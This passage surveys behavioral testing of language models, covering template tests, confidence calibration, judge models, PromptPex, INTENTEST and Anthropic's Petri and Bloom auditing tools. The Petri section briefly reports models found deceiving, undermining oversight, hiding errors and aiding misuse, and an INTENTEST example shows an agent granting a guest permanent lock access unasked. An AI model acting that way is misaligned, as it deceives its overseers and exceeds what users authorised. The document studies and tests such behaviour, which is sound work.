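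A program that rates text quality put 2.3% of the cases from one set of templates in its lowest category before expansion and 47.3% afterward. These ratings measure how well the sentences read, and a well-written sentence can still have the wrong label.

A tester could instead compare the target model with a stronger language model, as the tool SYNTHEVAL does, but then the result depends on how reliable the stronger model is.

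### Newer language models

TestAug's validity rates are for GPT-3, and language models have improved greatly since then. Two recent studies of ordinary software give a rough idea of what newer models can do. In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026), one language model listed behaviors that programs should have, and another judged 95.7% of the 20,729 behaviors valid. People checked 50 of the accepted behaviors and confirmed 48. With such a small sample, the share of accepted behaviors that are valid could plausibly be from 87% to 99%.

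In *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), people rated test cases for 52 software use cases without knowing who had written them. They rated the human-written cases the most correct. The average completeness ratings were 4.04 for the human-written cases, 3.91 for GPT-4o's and 3.61 for Llama 3.1's.

Labeled sentences are a different task, so these figures may not carry over. But even a 4% error rate would be too high for some target models. GPT-4o failed only 2.2% of the sentiment cases from human-written templates. If a generator mislabeled 4% of its cases and GPT-4o really failed 2.2% of the rest, about 65% of the apparent failures would be false. Test cases from better proposer models will therefore still need checking if target models improve too.

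### Cases without an agreed answer

More careful checking helps when a test case has a right answer. Most cases in AEON's sample did, as only 21 of the 500 were very hard for people or got three different labels. For other inputs, people understand the sentence but still disagree about what the model should do.

AdaTest's users expected a sentiment classifier not to label "I am a cancer survivor" negative. Readers may disagree, since some may hear pride in the sentence while others think of the illness. The expectation makes sense for a company that sorts customer feedback, because the company would otherwise count some customers as less satisfied just for saying who they are. This justification depends on how the company uses the model, so collecting more labels would not establish it. AdaTest++ gives testers a "Not Sure" label for cases like this.

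A fairness test doesn't need a correct label if it checks only that the model's answer stays the same when one group replaces another in a sentence. ALiCT uses this kind of test and counts a case as passed if fewer than 10% of the replacements change the answer. Someone still has to choose that threshold and decide which groups the model should treat alike in which sentences.

The correct label is harder to determine for hate speech. ALiCT puts "I do not think that" before a real hateful post and expects the label "not hateful". GPT-3.5 failed 98.2% of these cases, but only 3.8% of HateCheck's short sentences that negate hate. A post that repeats a long string of abuse to reject it may still hurt the people it mentions, and some platforms would want to remove it.

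ALiCT's rules are also inconsistent. One puts "why do you like to say that" before a hateful post and labels the result "hateful", although the question could easily come from someone who objects. Another adds that such statements "are hurtful" and labels the result "not hateful". GPT-3.5 labeled nearly everything in both tests hateful, so it failed 0.1% of the first and 99.6% of the second. The correct label for the first test depends on a platform's policy on people who quote abuse to challenge it.

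The label for political speech, such as that in AdaTest's study of Perspective, can depend on who gives it. Suppose 55% of raters find a statement toxic. A majority of three raters will call it toxic about 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. The larger panel gives a more stable label only because it measures a nearly even split more precisely. If the raters came from a group in which 45% found the statement toxic, the larger panel would give the opposite label just as reliably.

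HateCheck's labels are dependable partly because it leaves out disputed behaviors such as hateful jokes, but moderators have to deal with those too. A platform can test disputed cases once it has written down its own rule for them. For example, a model that flags a post quoting a slur to condemn it fails the test if the platform allows such posts, but passes if the platform removes every slur.

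## How confident the discovered failures are

A failure rate counts the target model's wrong answers but not how much probability the model gave them. Suppose two sentiment classifiers each fail 30% of a test. One gives its wrong labels probabilities around 0.55, and the other around 0.99. If a developer sends every prediction with a probability below 0.9 to a human reviewer, the reviewer will see all of the first classifier's errors and none of the second's.

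### What CheckList's pass rules imply

CheckList's published tables contain only failure rates, but its pass rules put some limits on the probabilities. For the two-label models, BERT and RoBERTa, Ribeiro and colleagues treated a probability of "positive" between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral, so what a failure implies depends on the expected label:

| Expected label | The case fails if the probability of "positive" is | So the model gave |
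|---|---|---|
| Neutral | at most 1/3, or at least 2/3 | one of the labels at least 2/3 |
| Positive or neutral | at most 1/3 | "negative" at least 2/3 |
| Negative | above 1/3 | "positive" more than 1/3 |

In the test with a negation at the end of the sentence, where the right label is positive or neutral, BERT therefore assigned "negative" a probability of at least 2/3 in every failure. These are real errors made with some confidence, although the rule treats probabilities of 0.67 and 0.99 the same.

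The neutral tests are harder to interpret. BERT failed 94.6% of short neutral sentences and RoBERTa failed 81.8%, so both usually gave one label a probability of at least 2/3. But passing required a fairly even split between "positive" and "negative", which the models had not been trained to produce because their training data had no neutral label.

When the expected label is negative, we can infer almost nothing about a model's confidence from a failure. A two-label model that gives "negative" a probability of 0.60 and "positive" 0.40 fails such a case because CheckList counts the prediction as neutral, even though the right label had the higher probability. For a three-label classifier, a failure shows only that some wrong label had a probability of at least one third.

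CheckList's users already supply the probability of each label, so they could use a few lines of code to count the failures where the model's predicted label had a probability above 0.9. No published study appears to have done this for CheckList's own tests.

### Why AdaTest's failures look so confident

AdaTest does use the probabilities, because its users read only the suggestions with the highest failure scores. Ribeiro and Lundberg found many confident failures this way but don't say what share of all failures these were.

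We can't use the saved cases to estimate what share of all failures are confident. Suppose a classifier fails 40 of 200 valid suggestions, and 10 of those failures have a probability above 0.9. Confident failures then make up 25% of all failures. A user who reads the top 12 suggestions saves all 10 confident failures and two others, so the share among the saved failures is 83%. The next round probably increases the bias, because the new prompts favor high-scoring cases.

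A tester could estimate the true share by labeling a random sample of the suggestions before AdaTest sorts them. The estimate would still apply only to the kinds of sentences the proposer model writes. The bias helps testers who want to find confident failures rather than count them.

### A 0.9 threshold for human review

The probability of "positive" rises from "This is not good" to the sentence about eggs, which shows which errors a confidence threshold would catch. Microsoft's service has three labels, so the probability of "positive" also limits how high the probabilities of the other two can be. The table uses a threshold of 0.9, and a person would review every prediction whose highest probability is below it.

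| Case | Probability of "positive" | Top probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0 | 0.50 to 1 | Passes; may or may not go to a person |
| The pizza | 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.72 | Passes, but goes to a person |
| The Thai escargot | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fails, and a person can correct it |
| The eggs | 0.94 | 0.94 | Fails, and nobody sees it |

The threshold catches one of the two errors, but it also sends a reviewer the pizza sentence, which the service handled correctly. AdaTest's search favors confident errors, which the threshold doesn't send for review. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, but a developer can't rely on the threshold to catch the errors AdaTest finds.

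### SYNTHEVAL's search for disagreements

AdaTest needs an expectation for each topic before it can rank anything. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, rank sentences without one, by comparing the target model with a second model, which they call the reference model. For sentiment analysis, the process went like this:

1. The researchers took five words from each of 100,000 sentences in a collection of film reviews. LLaMA2 7B, an open language model, continued each fragment, and they kept the first sentence of the result.
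2. The target model classified all 100,000 sentences. So did LLaMA2, which also served as the reference model, with four examples in its prompt.
3. The researchers sorted the sentences by the gap between the two models' probabilities for the same label and kept the top 10,000.
4. People studied those 10,000. They looked for phrases that occurred often, such as "was blown away", and read the sentences with the largest gaps.
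5. They turned each suspected weakness into a template with a known label, filled it with many words, and measured the target model's accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues tested two target models: DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and a large RoBERTa model trained on 15 sentiment data sets. On a standard set of film reviews, RoBERTa scored 92.4%, DistilBERT 91.0% and the reference model 93.0%. The search led to 12 challenging patterns, and the table shows accuracy on five of the templates.

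| Example | Right label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." | Positive | 2.78% | 10.17% |
| "I thought this book was nice. I was wrong." | Negative | 44.84% | 57.29% |
| "It isn't true that this book isn't nice." | Positive | 0% | 76.87% |
| "I was blown away by this book." | Positive | 0% | 98.80% |
| "This book is a perfect little atrocity." | Negative | 0% | 0% |

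Guessing would score 50%, so RoBERTa's 10.17% suggests that it usually relied on the word "awful" and ignored the correction. The paper also reports that RoBERTa failed on 3,731 of 4,814 sentences from a similar template that ended with "But I was wrong." Its accuracy there was 22.5%, so the word "but" may have helped a little.

The same process gave eight patterns for toxicity detection. One arose because LLaMA2, the generator, sometimes added random characters to the end of a sentence. When the researchers appended 60–70 such characters to plainly hateful sentences, both target models' accuracy fell below 6%, while adding ten had little effect.

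People still do the most important part of the work, and they can miss patterns. They also noticed that the models often misread irony, but they couldn't write a template for it. Like CheckList, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on the finished templates but not the probabilities the models assigned to their wrong answers.

### What a large gap proves

For the sentences in the ranking, the gap puts a limit on confidence. Let $p \ge 1/2$ be the probability the target model assigns to its own answer, and $q$ the probability the reference model assigns to the same label. The gap is $g = |p - q|$.

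Suppose $g > 1/2$. If $q$ were the larger of the two, it would have to exceed $p + 1/2 \ge 1$, which is impossible. So $p$ is larger, and

$$q = p - g < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With two labels, this means that the reference model prefers the other one. Its probability for its own answer is $1 - q$. The two models' confidences are therefore

$$p = g + q \ge g \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - q = g + (1 - p) \ge g.$$

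Each model gives its own answer a probability at least as large as the gap. In one of the paper's examples of irony, the gap was 0.69, so DistilBERT gave "positive" and LLaMA2 gave "negative" a probability of at least 0.69 each. When the gap is above 0.9, one of the two models is wrong with more than 0.9 confidence, so a 0.9 confidence threshold would miss the error.

The gap doesn't show which model is wrong. When two models disagree about a choice between two labels, exactly one is right, provided the sentence has a correct label. LLaMA2, the reference model, was only 0.6 points more accurate than RoBERTa on the film reviews, so a disagreement there was almost as likely to be LLaMA2's error as RoBERTa's. People therefore have to read the sentences and verify the patterns with labeled templates.

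Some of the top 10,000 may not be disagreements. If the benchmark error rates (7.6% for RoBERTa and 7.0% for LLaMA2) held for the generated sentences, the models would disagree on at most 14.6% of them, and on far fewer if they often made the same errors. The rest of the list would be sentences that both models labeled the same way but with different confidence.

The argument fails with three labels. A target model might give "positive" 0.90, while the reference model gives it 0.35 and the other two labels 0.33 and 0.32. The gap is 0.55, but both models predict "positive". Zhao and colleagues tested only two-label tasks and acknowledge that tasks with more labels would need a different measure.

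### Errors that both models share

If the target model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong label and the reference model assigns 0.95 to the same label, the gap is only 0.02. The sentence therefore ranks near the bottom of the list, below thousands of others that nobody reads, even though both models are confidently wrong.

Models tend to get the same inputs wrong, so LLaMA2 probably shares more of RoBERTa's errors than the 7% or so expected if the two erred independently. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four recent language models from Chinese companies on HateCheck. All four failed the same 26 cases, compared with about 2.7 expected from independent errors, even allowing for some HateCheck tests being harder than others. On film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, all four misclassified the same 170 texts, compared with 0.14 expected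 from independent errors.

Some of these shared errors are debatable. In 24 of the 26 HateCheck cases, the text (for example, "You are human garbage") abused an individual or a group that HateCheck doesn't count as protected. HateCheck labels these texts not hateful, but all four models used a broader definition. Many of the shared film-review errors involved texts edited from negative to positive that still sounded sarcastic or negative. The true number of shared errors is therefore probably lower, but a method that looks for disagreement between models would miss both the real errors and the disputed labels.

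### Calibration and abstention on template-built tests

A direct measurement needs both the probabilities and the right answers. The usual measure is calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. In an example from *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), if a model makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.9, then 90 should be correct. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

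$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is a bin, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence.

A well-calibrated model can still make many of its errors with high confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 900 predictions at 0.95 confidence and 100 at 0.60. It will make 45 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, so 53% of its errors are above 0.9. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore treats the share of errors made at 0.9 or above as a separate measure.

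The best evidence for a behavioral test comes from HANS, which checks whether a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), its templates generate examples on which simple shortcuts fail. For instance, "The lawyer thanked the judge" contains the same words as "The judge thanked the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. HANS works much like a large set of minimum functionality tests.

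In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a BERT model on the 30,000 HANS cases and on SNLI, a collection of human-written sentence pairs. The last row of the table is calculated from their results.

| | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 68.1% | 48.1% |
| Predictions above 0.9 | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Accuracy above 0.9 | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| Share of all errors that are above 0.9 | 8% | 22% |

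Acting only on BERT's confident predictions would raise accuracy by 22 points on SNLI but not at all on HANS, because there BERT was as likely to be wrong when it was confident as when it wasn't. This BERT was weak even on ordinary text, so the exact numbers may not apply to better models.

The researchers also tried several ways to correct its confidence. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen on ordinary labeled data, which usually makes the probabilities less extreme. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. UAT-LITE, their own method, uses the variation between these runs to give unstable words less influence. The error counts below are calculated from their results on HANS.

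| Method | Predictions above 0.9 | Accuracy on them | Errors above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,626 | 48.3% | 3,425 |
| Temperature scaling | 1,875 | 39.5% | 1,134 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2,650 | 43.9% | 1,486 |
| UAT-LITE | 2,061 | 44.7% | 1,140 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 629 | 33.9% | 416 |

Every method reduced the number of confident errors, but mainly by making the model less confident overall. Predictions whose confidence stayed above 0.9 were wrong more often than before. Hossain and colleagues call the last combination the most reliable, yet on HANS two-thirds of its most confident predictions were wrong.

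They tested a deep ensemble, which averages five separately trained copies of a model, only on data similar to its training data, where it reduced calibration error from 0.082 to 0.060 on the same kind of task. It is unclear whether an ensemble would help on HANS, because copies trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer. Earlier work gives little reason to expect an easy fix. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) used 17 data sets to compare ways of deciding when a model should abstain, and none consistently beat using the top probability.

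Larger models were much more accurate and better calibrated on HANS. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text, on 300 HANS cases. The two with fewer than a billion parameters were right 74% and 68% of the time, with calibration errors of about 0.18 and 0.19. The five with about three billion or more were right 89–94% of the time, with calibration errors between 0.025 and 0.087.

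The small models mostly failed on HANS cases where a sentence contains a clause that doesn't follow from it. For example, "If the judge resigned, the lawyer celebrated" contains "the judge resigned" but doesn't imply it. The models got only 16–21% of these cases right, although they handled the other kinds reasonably well. An average over all of HANS would hide this difference.

Delaunay used temperature scaling to reduce one small model's calibration error from 0.189 to 0.037, while Hossain and colleagues reduced BERT's only from 0.309 to 0.228. Delaunay's reduction was probably larger because Delaunay chose the scaling factor using other HANS cases, while Hossain and colleagues used ordinary data. Correcting a model's confidence on a weakness this way requires labeled examples of it, so a developer must already have found the weakness.

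Testers also need to check what a confidence score means. Delaunay found that the "confidence" returned by the software running these models was only the top probability, rescaled. For one prediction with a top probability of 0.896, the current version of the software would return 0.844 and an older version 0.632. A threshold of 0.9 on that score is therefore stricter than the same threshold on the probability.

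### What language models say about their own confidence

Many language models offered through a company's service don't provide probabilities for their answers, so developers ask them to state their confidence as a number. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that these numbers are often too high, but they can still help identify errors. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which tested recent models on reasoning and agent tasks, the fifth of answers with the lowest stated confidence contained 45% of all errors, compared with about 20% if the numbers had been meaningless. However, even among the tenth of answers with the highest stated confidence, one in ten was wrong.

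Computed probabilities can also be far too high. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which two smaller open models assigned a probability of at least 0.95. One of the models was right on 73.8% of these. Discarding the least confident fifth raised its accuracy to 79.3%, so most of the errors remained.

Unlike those two studies, Wang and Song used behavioral tests. In September 2026, they asked four models for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason for each HateCheck case. All four were accurate, averaging 95.3–96.6% over the hateful and harmless cases. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for 84% of its errors. If only cases with confidence below 0.9 had been sent to a person, that person would have seen only about one in six of the model's errors.

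MiniMax's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figures were 93% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 90% for DeepSeek Flash, so a confidence threshold would probably work better for those two if the developer set it separately for each model. The paper gives the share of errors made with confidence above 0.9 only for MiniMax. It covers none of the leading American models, and no comparable figures for them on HateCheck or CheckList appear to be available.

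A model can be well calibrated and still do poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence. On ordinary sentiment data, *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports calibration errors of only 3–10 points, but right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 66–82% of the time. A developer who wants to use a confidence threshold should therefore measure how many errors it catches instead of relying on a good calibration score.

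Thresholds also don't remove differences between groups. Hy4 Preview, one of Wang and Song's models, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The models' average confidence in their errors did not differ systematically between groups. If a threshold sent half of the missed statements about every group to a person, and that person corrected them all, the gap would still be about four points.

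## Testing models that write free text

A sentiment classifier returns one of a few labels, so a program can compare its answer with the correct label. When a language model shortens an email, many answers may be good. A tester can't list them all, so the expectation has to describe what the good answers have in common.

### Properties and relations

In their 2023 essay *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Ribeiro and Lundberg show how this works with an email assistant. They wrote a prompt that has ChatGPT edit text the user highlights, following a typed instruction such as "make it more concise".

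Some tests check a property of a single output. A shortened email should have fewer characters than the original and still contain everything important. If the instruction is to add an emoji, the rest of the text should stay the same. Other tests check a relation between two outputs, as in metamorphic testing. Adding "please" to an instruction should hardly affect the content of the answer, and "much more concise" should have a stronger effect than "more concise". These last two checks are free-text versions of CheckList's INV and DIR tests, respectively.

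Ribeiro and Lundberg tried the assistant on 60 emails, half written by ChatGPT and half from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose staff emails are public. For one test, they generated ten new emails, each with a reminder to water the plants.

| Instruction | Expectation | What checked it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline politely | The reply is a polite refusal | ChatGPT | 53.3% |
| Shorten the email without losing anything important | The text is shorter | A character count | Almost none |
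| The same | All the important information is still there | ChatGPT | 8.3% |
| Extract the action items | The list mentions watering the plants | ChatGPT | 4 of 10 |
| Extract the action items, with the instruction in two wordings | Both lists mean the same | ChatGPT | 16.7% |

In most of the failures, ChatGPT wrote no reply, which a better prompt could probably fix. The 53.3% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT was bad at polite refusals.

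The reminder about the plants lets testers check the assistant without labeled data. They put it in the email themselves, so they know a correct list must include it, whatever else the email contains. But this test can't detect action items that the assistant makes up. The last test in the table checks only consistency, so it misses items that the assistant always overlooks.

To learn more about the 8.3% of emails that the assistant had shortened badly, Ribeiro and Lundberg showed them to ChatGPT and asked for 20 more that would cause the same problem. The assistant failed on 23.5% of the new ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe this as a rough imitation of AdaTest and say they don't yet have enough data to know whether the pattern is real. Their caution is justified, because 8.3% of 60 emails is only five failures, and the second rate comes from even fewer emails.

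They also reject an assumption behind CheckList, that developers know how people will use a system, writing, "In hindsight, this was a terrible assumption". When they asked ChatGPT to list uses for the email assistant, it suggested coming up with ideas for a reply. They hadn't thought of that, although they were using ChatGPT to come up with ideas at the time.

### Letting a model judge the output

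A program can check the length of a shortened email but not whether it has lost something important. In *PromptPex*, Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the requirements in prompts into ordinary code that checks the outputs. For an instruction like "rewrite this paragraph more clearly", the code could check only superficial things, such as whether the names were kept. The usual alternative is a judge model, which reads the output and answers a question about it.

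Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that ChatGPT can grade its own output because judging is often easier than writing. A writer has to plan ahead and satisfy every requirement at once, while a judge can check a finished text for one requirement at a time. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was supposed to start its answers with an adverb but started one with "Great". When asked whether each answer began with an adverb, it correctly identified the one that didn't.

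This doesn't hold for every property. In another of their examples, GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell which of two models had solved a quadratic equation correctly, even when it could solve the equation itself. A judge from the same family as the target model may also share its errors and so miss them.

Ribeiro and Lundberg want judges with high precision, meaning that most of the failures a judge flags are real. They argue that a missed failure only makes the test less thorough, while a false alarm makes testers distrust it. That is sensible for someone looking for bugs, but someone who wants to know how often a model fails, or which of two models is better, also needs to know how many failures the judge misses.

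Let $f$ be the real failure rate, $s$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $h$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a failure rate of

$$r = s f + h(1-f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{r-h}{s-h}.$$

Suppose the judge that flagged 8.3% of the emails catches 90% of real failures ($s = 0.9$) and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs ($h = 0.03$). The real failure rate would be about 6.1%, and a third of the flagged emails would be false alarms. A tester can estimate $s$ and $h$ by grading a random sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the judge passed, because they contain the failures it missed.

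The percentage of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree can look high for a poor judge. Suppose a person fails 5 of 100 outputs, and the judge flags 6, including 3 of those 5. They agree on 95 outputs. But a judge that passed everything would also agree on 95. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them fails an output. For the judge that flags 6, $p_e = 0.05 \times 0.06 + 0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.896$, and kappa is 0.52. For the one that passes everything, kappa is 0.

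*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested developers' published safety claims about two commercial models. Automated classifiers flagged 312 failures, but people confirmed only 19 of them (6.1%).

### Templates with computed answers

In some free-text tasks, a program can check the final answer no matter how the model explains it. School mathematics is the best-known example, and researchers still write tests for it using templates much like CheckList's.

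*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is based on GSM8K, a public collection of word problems. In one of them, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The researchers replaced the name, the relative and the numbers with slots, and stored the formula for the answer:

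$$\text{balls} = \text{total} - \text{blocks} - \text{animals} - \text{rings}.$$

GSM-Symbolic uses 100 templates for math word problems, with conditions on the numbers so that the answers make sense. Filling each template 50 times gives 50 test sets of 100 problems. In CheckList's terms, these are minimum functionality tests, except that a program computes a new answer for each case.

Most of the roughly 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. These drops would be expected if the models had seen the original problems in training, although some of the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder.

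They also pointed to how much the scores varied between the 50 sets. For Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap that large, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gets about 80% of problems right, its scores on sets of 100 will vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to 4 points. Over 50 sets, that could put the best and worst as much as 18 points apart.

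Scores dropped most when the problems included a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, someone picks kiwis for three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the ordinary templates and 63.1% with such remarks, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 92.7% and 77.4%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best models of 2024 already got well over 90% of the ordinary templates right, so those templates can hardly distinguish between the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. The design is still useful when a model may have memorized the published questions.

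In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 30 sample exams for professional software testers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the 65% pass mark on every exam. Because the exams and their answers are online, the models might have seen them in training, so the researchers also tested two models on 515 altered questions, with changes such as synonyms or reordered options.

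Reordering the options exposes a model that has memorized "the answer is c", but not one that has memorized the text of the correct option. Changing the numbers in a word problem exposes both, because the old answer is now wrong. But few exam questions about software testing use a formula, so most can't be checked this way.

### PromptPex

Developers increasingly build features by writing a prompt and sending it to a language model along with each user's input. They need to know whether the model follows the prompt, and whether a cheaper model would follow it too if they switched. PromptPex, a tool by Sharma and colleagues, generates tests for this from the prompt alone.

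One of the researchers' examples is a prompt that takes a sentence and a word from it and asks for the word's part of speech, as a short tag such as "JJ" for an adjective. PromptPex processes it like this:

1. GPT-5 describes what a valid input looks like. Here that is a natural-language sentence and a single word from it.
2. GPT-5 lists rules that every output must follow, such as returning only the tag, with no other text.
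3. GPT-5 writes the opposite of each rule. If the rule is to return one tag, the opposite might be to return several.
4. For each rule and each opposite, GPT-5 writes test inputs. The opposite leads it to ambiguous words like "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might tempt a model to return two tags.
5. The target models run the prompt on all the test inputs.
6. A judge model, o4-mini, decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

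PromptPex's judge is given the prompt and the output but not the input. It can detect that a model wrote "Output: JJ" when the prompt asked for the tag alone, but not that the right tag was "NN". PromptPex therefore tests whether an output has the required form, not whether it is correct. To test correctness, a developer has to add the right answers by hand.

Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four open models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's gpt-oss. As a baseline, they asked GPT-5 directly for varied and challenging tests. PromptPex's tests led to more violations than the baseline tests in all four models, and the difference was largest for gpt-oss, the strongest model. Tests based on the opposites of the rules led to more violations than tests based on the rules themselves.

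Finding more violations is a good sign only if the violations are real. The researchers report no comparison between o4-mini's verdicts and people's, and they acknowledge that language models aren't fully reliable judges. The tested models' outputs were also partly random, and each test ran only once per model, so a second run could give different results.

The validity of the inputs is uncertain too. Another judge model rated nearly all of them valid, but people might disagree. In discussing the part-of-speech prompt, Sharma and colleagues first treat made-up words as invalid inputs, then praise PromptPex for producing valid inputs that use made-up words like "shenative".

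They also tested whether the rules capture the whole prompt. They replaced the prompt's own requirements with the extracted rules and compared how often the two versions led to violations. The cosine similarity was 96.8%, but this measure ignores scale. If one version led to violations in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of tests on the four models, and the other led to twice as many on each model, the similarity would still be 100%.

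The rules may help developers most before any test runs, by showing what the prompt leaves out. A judge model found an average of 89% of the rules in the prompt, and many of the others filled gaps in it. For example, one prompt asked for the category of a news article but didn't specify whether the model could add an explanation, so GPT-5 added a rule against it. Unless a developer checked that rule, tests made from it would enforce GPT-5's guess about what the developer wanted.

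### Tests for agents that act

If a model acts through other software, a tester can check what it does instead of what it writes. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, generate tasks for such agents from the documentation of the functions they can call. One of their examples is a smart lock with a function that gives guests access between a start time and an end time. They distinguish three situations:

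| User's request | What the agent should do | What an agent based on GPT-4o mini did |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: one hour of access for a guest tomorrow at 10:00 | Grant it | Entered February 29, 2022, a date that doesn't exist |
| Impossible: access every week, which the lock doesn't support | Refuse or warn the user | Gave the guest permanent access |
| Incomplete: access "tomorrow", with no times | Ask for the times | Gave access for the whole day |

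A language model writes a simple task for each kind of value that a function can take, then rewords it to make it harder without changing what the user wants. Running an agent is slow, so a small language model first estimates which rewordings will cause trouble. It computes how probable the user's original intention is, given the reworded task:

$$\sum_i \log P\big(I_i \mid u', I_{<i}\big),$$

where $I$ is a written description of the intention, $I_i$ is its $i$-th word or word fragment, and $u'$ is the reworded task. The tasks with the lowest values go to the agent first.

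Feng and colleagues report that this finds errors with fewer runs than other methods. But the ranking also favors invalid cases, as AdaTest's failure scores do. Here, the invalid cases are rewordings that changed the user's intention and that the filtering language model failed to remove.

### Petri and Bloom

Some behaviors show up only over a long conversation. A model may start to agree with a user's delusion after twenty messages, or hide a mistake it made while doing a task. Anthropic has released two open-source tools that use models to write such situations, act them out and grade the results.

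Petri came first. The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance* describes how it works and names Meridian Labs as its current maintainer. A researcher writes a seed instruction in plain language, such as "See whether a bookkeeping assistant admits an error that nobody else has noticed" (an invented example). A proposer model, called the auditor, turns this into a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use, such as the contents of an account file. After many turns, a judge model scores the transcript for concerning behavior.

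Anthropic first applied Petri to 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. According to Anthropic, testing an idea about how a model might behave takes only minutes of hands-on work. That covers setup, but someone still has to read the transcripts to check whether a high score reflects real misbehavior.

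A few months later, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced *Bloom*, which measures one behavior at a time. The researcher describes the behavior, and a model works out what would count as an example of it. Models then invent scenarios that might bring it out, act them out with the target model, and score how strongly the behavior appears. This gives an estimate of how often the behavior occurs and how severe it is. Like any failure rate, the estimate depends on the mix of test cases, which in Bloom is chosen by a model.

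One reason to generate scenarios is that fixed tests go out of date. According to Anthropic, tests can end up in the training data of new models, and models can become so capable that a test no longer measures anything interesting. Bloom can write new scenarios for every model, but this makes results harder to compare because an older model may have faced easier scenarios.

The table shows what people still contribute to each tool.

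| | PromptPex | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The prompt to be tested | Seed instructions | A description of one behavior |
| Scoring criteria | The prompt's own requirements | A list of concerning behaviors | The description, and any other qualities to score |
| Review | Correcting the rules, checking violations, adding right answers | Reading transcripts | Labeling a sample by hand, reading transcripts |

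Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's scores with their own labels for 40 transcripts. The rank correlation was 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of judge matters even between two models from one company. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge ranked the transcripts in the same order as people did. Bloom also reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, though smaller differences between ordinary models are probably harder to detect.

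A high rank correlation with people's scores shows that the judge orders transcripts correctly, but the judge may still flag too many or too few of them. Suppose people give five transcripts scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge always gives two points more. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if a score of 7 or more counts as misbehavior, people find it in one transcript and the judge finds it in three. Such a judge is good enough for finding out which of two models is worse, but a developer who wants to report how often a model misbehaves needs to compare the judge's verdicts with people's.

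### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people's grades aren't fixed, although all these measures of agreement treat them as if they were. They built a tool that suggests criteria for a prompt's outputs and writes checks for each criterion, some as code and some as questions for a judge model. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

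Nine industry practitioners tried it. As they graded outputs, they wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. They also reinterpreted existing criteria, sometimes to suit what the model could do. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before they see outputs, because they work out the criteria partly by grading.

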